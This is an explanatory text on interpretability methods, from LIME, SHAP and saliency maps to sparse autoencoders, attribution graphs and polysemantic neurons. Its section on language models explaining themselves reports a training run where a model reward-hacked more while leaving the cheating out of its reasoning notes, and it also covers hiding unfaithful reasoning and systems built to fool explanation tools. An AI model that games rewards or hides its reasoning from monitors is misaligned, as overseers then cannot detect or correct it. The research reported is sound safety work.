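LIME attributes 23.3 points to the late payments and SHAP attributes 12.5 because they measure different things. LIME estimates how much paying late changes the applicant's risk, while SHAP compares the applicant with the average borrower. Neither number is a mistake, but an applicant could easily misread SHAP's figures. Subtracting its 17.5 points for debts from the 60% risk suggests that clearing the debts would leave a risk of 42.5%, when the true figure is 20%.

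SHAP values are harder to calculate for real models. Twenty variables have over a million combinations, so programs often estimate the values from a sample of them. To average out the unknown variables, programs commonly assume that the variables are unrelated and fill in values from other people. They might combine a 19-year-old's age with somebody else's 30 years in the same job, and so run the black box on a person who couldn't exist.

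### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that affected a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label, such as "husky", would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. The program calculates this for every pixel and shows the largest values as bright spots.

These maps are often speckled, so researchers have developed variants. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank image, fades in the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way. GradCAM uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while working back through the layers, which gives a sharp picture.

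Even an accurate saliency map shows only where the important pixels are. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first map might conclude that the network had recognised the dog.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "with 3,000 more in income, you would have been accepted". To find one, a program looks for the smallest change to the inputs that gets the output past the cutoff. In the small loan model, clearing the debts lowers the risk to 20%, which is low enough for approval. A clean payment record lowers it only to 30%, so that alone wouldn't have changed the decision.

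If the bank ran the model on the changed application, the statement is true of that model, but it may still be poor advice. An applicant who changes jobs to earn 3,000 more might score lower for having less time in the new one, and the bank might replace the model before the applicant reapplies. The applicant also has to understand the variables. Rossberg and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" is too low, which is little help to someone who doesn't know what the bank means by that.

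### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong

Rudin's main argument against explaining black boxes goes roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would compute the same thing, so people could use it instead of the black box.
2. If people could also read that explanation, the model would have been interpretable all along. A readable explanation of a true black box must therefore differ from it somewhere.
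3. People can't know whether the explanation is right in the case in front of them.
4. So they can't trust the explanation, or the black box it is supposed to justify.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. The explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

The first two steps are sound if the explanation is a second model meant to stand in for the first. But an explanation can leave things out and still be true. "Without the debts, your risk would have been 20%" is correct, though it describes only one person's case. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted in 2016 that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They asked only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

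Step 3 is also too strong. The bank can run both the black box and the explanation on the applicant and compare the results, as with LIME's 57.8% and the model's 60%. But this checks only the output, and Rudin's stronger objection is that the explanation may give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. A second model could closely reproduce its predictions using race, and give the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That explanation would be false, because the first model never uses race.

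Anyone who can run the model can catch this error by changing only a defendant's race and seeing that the prediction stays the same. ProPublica couldn't run this test on COMPAS because it had only the scores of real people. Rudin criticises the news organisation for fitting a linear model that included race and then concluding that COMPAS depended on race. That criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which holds regardless of which variables COMPAS uses.

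Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Those terms describe SHAP well, since its shares are true statements about averages. A partial explanation does no harm if readers know what it leaves out, but a refused applicant who sees "high debts: 17.5" will probably take it as a prediction of what would happen without the debts.

### How the methods did in tests

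In 2018, researchers still had no agreed way to tell a good saliency map from one that merely looked convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until it had lost everything it had learned. A map that depends on what the network learned should change greatly. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. This network did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

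Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and a method that combines it with GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative values in its maps soon lost any relation to the originals, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several layers. One reason is that the method multiplies its result by the image, which leaves traces of the image in the map.

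*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the 2018 tests depended on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from those for a random one, so the method can be useful. But a map that outlines the only object in a photograph is weak evidence that the network recognised it. Researchers still use the 2018 tests on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

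In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could fool LIME and SHAP, which both feed a model artificial copies of an input. The researchers built a system that discriminated when an input looked like a real person's data and used a harmless rule when it looked like an artificial copy. Because LIME and SHAP learned mainly from the copies, they could report harmless reasons for discriminatory decisions. This matters to a regulator examining a vendor with something to hide, though it doesn't show that the methods mislead people about ordinary models. A better check would be to submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in race.

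The methods also disagree about which input variables drove a prediction, and Selbæk and Hammer (2026) say in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that this happens routinely. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since LIME and SHAP measure different things, but a bank that can choose between several explanations can choose the most flattering one.

Even a single method can give different answers after a bank retrains its model on the same data. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), SHAP's ranking of the variables was unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets. The paper proves that this instability is unavoidable when variables are closely correlated. Suppose one model relies more on income, and an equally good one relies more on the ratio of debt to income. The ranking must then change when the bank switches models, unless it is wrong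 about one of them or declares a tie.

This is another effect of having many models with almost the same accuracy, not an error in SHAP, which may describe each model correctly. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking much more stable. The average helps a researcher who wants to know which variables matter in general. It is less helpful to someone refused on the basis of one particular model, because it partly describes models that had no role in the decision.

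*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more serious limit on what people can infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Suppose two models predict an applicant's risk from income alone. Both predict a risk of 30% at an income of 40,000, and both have an average prediction of 20%, so SHAP attributes +10 percentage points to income in each case. If the applicant's income rose to 45,000, the predicted risk would fall to 15% in one model and rise to 35% in the other. The applicant therefore can't tell from SHAP whether earning more would help.

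The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.
- *Linearity*: if a model just adds up a separate curve for each variable, each variable's share depends only on its own curve.

It also requires a flexible kind of model, such as an ordinary neural network, and a comparison group that includes people unlike the applicant. Under these conditions, no rule based on the shares is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling whether a small increase in a variable raises or lowers the output. Such a rule also can't reliably tell whether the variable matters at all near this case. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that some rules for admitting patients had no effect on the results, which doesn't follow in general.

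A guarantee has to hold for every model of the given kind, so SHAP could lack one and still do well on most of the models people use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran tests on eight standard data sets, and found that complete and linear methods could fail there too. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For a refused applicant, that means calculating the risk at several higher incomes, much as one would when searching for a counterfactual.

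### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer's study is more favourable to these methods. They reasoned that if an explanation really describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they took the shares given to a variable such as age across many training cases and averaged them within 20 age groups to produce a curve. They added up the curves for all the variables to make a new predictor, and tested it on cases that neither the black box nor the explanation had used. They did much the same for LIME.

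The experiments covered 13 real data sets and four kinds of black box. The SHAP predictor reproduced 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, compared with 54% for LIME. Shuffling the values along each SHAP curve made the predictor do worse than always guessing the average, so the information must have come from the explanation itself. LIME's figure is low partly because its fitting procedure shrinks the weights. When a regression was free to rescale the curves, LIME reached 76% and SHAP 82%.

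For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers also measured how well each predictor identified the real outcomes. They used the same measure as the sepsis study, in which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Black box, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear formula | 0.883 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

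Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view, though they don't claim to settle the argument. An organisation that keeps the black box gets the extra accuracy and can learn nearly as much about the task from SHAP curves as it would from the additive model.

The same table also supports Rudin. The additive model is readable and scored slightly higher than the predictor built from SHAP, so anyone who mainly wants curves to read could train that model and be sure they are faithful to it. The black box's advantage of 0.017 comes from combinations of variables, like the late payments and high debts that are worse together. Curves for single variables can't show these combinations, so the explanation leaves out the reason for choosing the black box.

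The study doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues either. A curve drawn from many people's SHAP values shows whether those values rise or fall with income, which one person's value doesn't show. A predictor can also reproduce a model's outputs for the wrong reasons, as in Rudin's example about race. An organisation could use this test to check whether its explanations capture the model as a whole, but it would still have to run the model again to answer one applicant's question.

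### When a language model explains itself

A chatbot can give a fluent reason for its answer when a user asks. The working notes of reasoning models differ from a LIME explanation because they can be part of the computation. For example, a model adding several numbers may need the intermediate results it writes down to reach the total. But the notes may leave out some of what affected the answer.

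One way to measure what a model omits from its written reasoning is to plant an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without hints about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. Comparing the answers in this way is a counterfactual test. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint.

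In October 2026, Google reported a more worrying case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes the company's safety work on its new model. To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing run in which a penalty for reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task properly) applied to that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that the run was small and not part of any model the company released.

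Under the penalty, the model used words associated with cheating 61% less often in its notes, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that it left out of its notes rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs are a fair measure of cheating, there were 126 cases by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left out of the notes rose from 11 to about 46.

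It is less reassuring here to reply that an explanation can be partial and still true. LIME leaves things out because its formula is short, whereas training in this run had rewarded the model for leaving out exactly what a supervisor would want to know. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, adds that Gemini models can control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's can. A model with more control could more easily keep something out of its written reasoning.

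Developers can avoid this pressure on the notes. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the notes, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure had caused the drop. OpenAI wanted to avoid such pressure when it hid o1's notes from users. But notes can be incomplete even without this pressure. At the start of Google's run, about one in nine cases of cheating went unmentioned.

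## Why large neural networks are hard to read

A model's written reasoning may leave things out, but researchers can look at the numbers inside the model instead. Anyone with the weights can print every parameter, record every activation (the number a neuron passes on) and rerun the same input as often as they like, but it is hard to work out what the numbers do.

### Having the numbers and understanding them

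In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope called AI systems "white boxes" and human brains black boxes. They used "white box" as computer security specialists do, for a system whose insides a tester can see and change. Parents and teachers can't adjust a child's synapses, so they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, but a neural network's developers can calculate which changes to its weights would produce the behaviour they want.

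Training works without anyone knowing what the weights are for. When training adjusted w and b in the one-variable loan formula, it used only the error and the number of late payments. The same calculus shows whether to raise or lower each of several billion weights in a large network.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that everyone should be able to agree on two facts. Developers can view and adjust every weight in a language model, which neuroscientists cannot do even with a mouse's brain. But it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation for why the model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" to some prompt, whereas an aeroplane's designers could probably explain fairly quickly why it tended to pitch left in low air pressure. Byrnes suggested that people say what they mean instead of using "black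 box" or "white box". *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also describes a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them, but gives having them as a reason for hope.

Belrose didn't dispute the point about decades but doubted that it mattered much, because training had a better record of making models behave well than research into their insides. The Gemini training run that Google described in October 2026 is a reason not to rely on that record, since its penalty reduced talk of cheating while signs of cheating increased. A developer who can adjust the weights but can't interpret them may not notice such a change.

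*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers lack an understanding of how large neural networks work because they design the training and not the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a network produce its outputs. Josh Batson, who works on it at Anthropic, described models in an interview with Lawfare as grown rather than engineered, and compared them to a horse that stops without its rider knowing why.

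This difficulty can limit where models are used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions and so sometimes bars them from using opaque models. Owning a model's weights wouldn't help a bank meet that requirement.

### The claim that researchers had solved it

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden that AI was no longer a black box, and it later told the British Parliament the same. Supporters of safety rules often mention the black box nature of AI, the firm wrote, but "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. Martin Casado, one of its partners, made the same claim at a US Senate forum.

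*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about the dangers of advanced AI, describes how researchers responded. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Casado conceded under questioning that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack had signed the letter to Biden along with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and more than a dozen others. Carmack said he hadn't proofread it and called the claim "clearly incorrect". According to the supplement, nobody is known to have corrected the record with either government.

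The firm did not say which advancements it meant. In one of the best-known results of 2023, Anthropic researchers found readable features in a language model, but that model had a single layer and was far too small to be useful. The firm also confused secrecy with complexity when it referred to open-source models, since publishing a model's weights doesn't make them readable.

The supplement is much more pessimistic. It guesses that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. It contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose engineers could have fully explained every number in it. The contrast is fair, but the fractions are guesses by people who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic, and nobody has a way to check them.

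### Scale, shared work and neurons with several meanings

The first obstacle is size. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has 8 billion parameters. Reading them aloud at one per second would take more than 250 years. The model also has about 459,000 neurons in 32 layers, and each neuron produces a new activation for every word or piece of a word in a text.

Large networks are harder to read because even a simple task can use many parts of the network. In 2022, researchers studied how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", and a programmer could find it with a line or two of code by picking the name that appears only once. They found that the model used more than two dozen attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation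 involves at least 1,600 channels, and it leaves out the neurons.

Researchers often study part of a network by disabling it and seeing what changes. In some networks, disabling one part at a time gives misleading results because later parts compensate for the loss, so a part that normally matters may appear useless. Other parts in these networks make the correct answer less likely.

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret too. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *AI interpretability is further along than I thought*, Sean Goedecke gives the example of a neuron that fires for mathematics, the fronts of cars and human feet. The usual explanation is that the network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. Some researchers argue that neurons are more readable than such examples suggest.

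### How several features fit into a few neurons

A feature is a concept or pattern that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of neuron activations.

Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show how two neurons can still represent three features if the features' directions are 120° apart. Suppose the features are "about dogs" at (0, 1), "in French" at (0.87, −0.5) and "legal language" at (−0.87, −0.5). The network adds the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature back, it multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adds the results,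 and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Features present | Activations | Reading for dogs | Reading for French | Reading for legal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French | (0.87, −0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs and French | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength. All three together cancel out, so the network can't distinguish text that has all of them from text that has none. Both neurons are polysemantic, since French raises the first and legal language lowers it, while the second responds to all three features.

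The arrangement works if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, then among texts with at least one feature, only about one in a hundred has more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, that proportion rises to four in seven, and the readings are usually wrong.

Real networks have much more room. In thousands of dimensions, huge numbers of directions can be almost perpendicular. A formula called the Welch bound gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap between d directions in m dimensions:

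largest overlap ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

An overlap of 0 means two directions are perpendicular, and an overlap of 1 means they are identical. With 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.03, or an angle of about 88°. The three directions in the example overlap by 0.5, ignoring the sign.

Superposition can also hide features from simple tests. Shi and colleagues describe a single neuron that carries two features, one that raises its activation and one that lowers it. Treating positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second works unless both are present. But a linear formula, which can only multiply the activation by one number and add another, never explains more than half of the variation in either feature. A researcher who used only linear formulas might wrongly conclude that the network had barely stored either feature.

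A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. If two features each lie along their own neuron and the network rotates both directions by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular and so don't overlap. Researchers can inspect the directions in toy models, where they chose the features themselves, but in a real language model they have to estimate them.

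### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features at a time. It looks for a set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, usually many more than there are neurons in the layer. For each list of activations x, it calculates how strongly each feature is present and rebuilds the list:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

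Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature, which can't be negative, and b is a constant. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ.

The penalty is needed because many combinations rebuild the same activations. In the example, dogs and French each at strength 1 give (0.87, 0.5). Dogs and French each at strength 2, with legal language at strength 1, give the same result because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both combinations have zero error, but the first has a penalty of 2λ and the second 5λ, so training favours the first.

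The penalty can also favour the wrong answer. An autoencoder with a spare direction can point it at (0.87, 0.5) and store "French text about dogs" as a separate feature, with a penalty of only λ. Researchers have seen autoencoders split one of a network's features into several narrower ones. The list of features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's size and the value of λ.

After training, people or another language model name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active at once. When Anthropic artificially strengthened a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in nearly every conversation.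 This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, which the matching texts alone could not show.

The autoencoders captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations of one layer of the model, so much of the model's activity remained unexplained. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder had evidently missed information that was important to GPT-4's performance.

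In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. The team compared them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. Detectors built from autoencoder features did worse on those unfamiliar kinds, and the team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. In the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda agreed that sparse autoencoders don't seem to do especially well compared with simple methods. He recommended trying the crudest method first, and said simply prompting the model had solved the last two problems his team tried.

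The comparison was a little unfair to autoencoders, because a probe works only if someone already knows what to look for. An autoencoder doesn't need anyone to name a concept first, so it could still suggest concepts that researchers would have missed. But they need to know whether those concepts come from the model. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's concepts come from the model. Some saliency maps had a similar problem, because they looked the same after researchers randomised the network's weights.

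### Tracing one answer

A list of active features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's researchers tried to fill that gap in 2025 with attribution graphs, which they applied to a model called Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has four main steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of features that are meant to be readable. Anthropic's had 30 million of them.
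2. Run one prompt and record which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, with an extra entry for whatever the replacement got wrong.
4. Remove the weak links and group similar features, so that people can read what is left.

When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features in the original model with California ones, and the answer changed to Sacramento. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state should have made no difference.

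Goedecke also writes that when the model composed rhyming verse, features for possible rhymes became active before it began the line, and that some features responded to the same concept in several languages. In some cases the model reached an answer first and then produced steps that appeared to justify it. This is direct evidence that a model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer, and researchers couldn't have got that evidence from the text alone.

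The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. The published examples come from the successful quarter. Goedecke, who is enthusiastic about the work, adds that the name of each feature is a human guess and that the model may be making finer distinctions than the name suggests.

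Shi and colleagues separate six claims that people may make about a feature. For the Texas feature they would be roughly as follows:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| The activations contain information about Texas | Some method predicts it better with the activations than without them |
| People can read that information accurately | A specified kind of formula recovers it within a stated error |
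| Researchers have found the right direction | The direction they recovered matches the network's own |
| The features can stand in for the activations | The model behaves the same when researchers swap them in |
| The network uses the feature to answer | Changing it changes the answer by the proposed route |
| The explanation describes the mechanism | It correctly predicts the effects of changes that nobody used in producing it |

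Swapping Texas for California is good evidence that the network uses the feature. Reading the texts that activate a feature is much weaker evidence, yet popular accounts often treat a well-named feature as an explanation of what the model does.

### Language models with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections for a researcher to trace.

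In one of their examples, a model writing Python code must close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model uses one neuron to detect a quotation mark and another to tell the two kinds apart. An attention head then carries the result to the end of the text, where the model picks the matching mark. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao says that half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain behaviours about as complicated as the one with Mary and John. People can often fully understand such a mechanism with a day's work.

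To check an explanation, the researchers replace the activation of every part outside the proposed mechanism with that part's average. If the model still closes quotation marks correctly, the remaining parts are enough for the task. Gao acknowledges that stricter tests exist, and that neurons picked at random from these models are much harder to interpret than the ones in the published examples. The team also built new models rather than explaining existing ones.

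These models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, a model that normally costs $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Rudin doubts that readable models must be worse at predicting loan defaults or crime, but present methods for language do involve a trade-off between readability and ability. Gao's next goal is a readable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

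### Full understanding or useful parts

Gao still thinks researchers should aim to understand neural networks completely. He compares the alternative to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a small clue, and the clues can mislead. A debugger, which lets a programmer stop the program and look inside, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from today's, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

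Gao doesn't claim that the field is close to its goal. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers measure progress with weaker tests. He considers this normal for a young field and proposes making the tests stricter as the methods improve.

One reply to Gao's essay objects that full understanding is probably impossible, because a capable model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer a single question with certainty, researchers would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the answer.

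Nanda has come to a similar view. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the hope of fully understanding models hadn't really worked out. He also described interpretability there as the biology of AI. Biology has few elegant laws, but people can do a great deal with what they know of it. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that current approaches are unlikely to produce highly reliable ways to check very capable systems. He would combine them with tests of behaviour, so that one method may catch what another misses.

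In 2024, the research lab Transluce showed that a partial tool can help fix a language model's mistake even when researchers understand very little of the network. Language models of the time often answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce had collected the texts that most strongly activated each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and trained another model to summarise them. When Llama gave the wrong answer, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, other dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. After the researchers suppressed those neurons, Llama answered correctly.

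Tools that can read only part of a model are less useful for showing that something is absent. Finding a neuron linked to Bible verses helps explain one wrong answer, but failing to find a plan to deceive doesn't show that the model has none, because the plan might be in the part that the tool can't read. Nanda accepts this limit. A model trained against such a tool may also learn to hide the signs that the tool detects. Supporters of full understanding hope that deeper explanations would be harder to evade, but so far such explanations exist only for small models.

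Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and still found an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They count six research programmes, including one on how abilities develop during training and another on getting models to interpret themselves. Others use AI to automate interpretation, which may be the only way to examine millions of features. People would then have to check explanations written by another model.

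## Whether single neurons have meanings people can state

Neurons are the obvious place to start interpreting a network, because training has already produced them. But so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things that many researchers gave up on interpreting them directly and turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence.

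### Cats, cars and two low scores

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars may be detecting a shared property that people overlook. *What are polysemantic neurons?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers "sleekness". If the neuron detected sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but when researchers generated images that strongly activated neurons like it, they found only cats and cars. That counts against sleekness, but it is weaker evidence that cats and cars share nothing the neuron could detect, because people may miss a pattern they aren't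 expecting.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A human rater scored neurons and autoencoder features for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, and the features scored far higher. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used one language model to describe the neurons of another. About 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

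A low score alone doesn't show whether a neuron has no meaning that anyone could state, or has one that the person or program describing it missed.

### A new reading of the old examples

Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, mostly blames the tools and the design of the early networks. He says the famous neuron detects a V shape. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, researchers had relied on images made by a program that adjusts pixels to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs included so many cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team kept the images closer to real photographs and also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation. Pointed fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat raise it, while round faces, balls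 and wheels lower it.

A commenter on *StefanHex's Shortform*, a series of posts by the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim, questions whether this changes anything. People have a word for V shapes but none for cat faces together with car fronts, so calling the neuron readable may only mean that its category matches one of ours. That is partly true, but the new description also helps people predict responses that the old one doesn't. Someone told only "cats and cars" would have no reason to expect the neuron to respond to a fireboat.

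The same team revisited a second example from 2020, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Researchers had thought the network was storing information about the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Leiphone reports that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has symmetrical sides, which helps the network recognise both dogs and cars.

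Old networks did have a problem in their later layers, where almost none of InceptionV1's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to design faults that made it hard for those layers to learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with improvements that engineers have since adopted for other reasons. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones a single neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones different neurons respond to different kinds.

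To test whether a shortage of neurons forces single neurons to respond to unrelated things, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. People could say what each of the ten detected. One detected curves and rings, for example, replacing ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

Heimersheim accepts the V-shape reading but finds this experiment unconvincing, because superposition works well only with large numbers of neurons. The Welch bound supports this objection. If a network stores ten times as many directions as it has dimensions, the largest overlap is at least 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions but at least 0.30 in ten. Features that share ten neurons therefore interfere much more than features that share 1,000, which favors merging similar features instead. The same network might still use superposition in a layer with thousands of neurons.

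### How neurons might acquire several uses

Some neurons respond to a strange mixture of things. Cammarata attributes this to neurons adding new uses that develop from old ones during training. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In Leiphone's example from images, a neuron that detects yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

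Although each step makes sense, the resulting neuron may not have a meaning people can state, because enough steps can connect almost any two things. Someone who wants to know whether the rapeseed neuron will respond to a photograph of a lemon still needs the whole list of its uses. Heimersheim likes the idea as an explanation of why related concepts end up in one neuron, but doesn't accept Cammarata's larger claim that it replaces superposition.

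### Poles, and what counts as one job

For current language models, Cammarata counts poles rather than neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many of these models a neuron's activation is

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^−g)

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, SiLU(g) is −0.14, so the activation is near zero for either value of u. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to what the model has computed so far. Positive and negative activations therefore change those values in opposite directions, and different texts may produce them, so each sign can need its own description.

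Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata's team didn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

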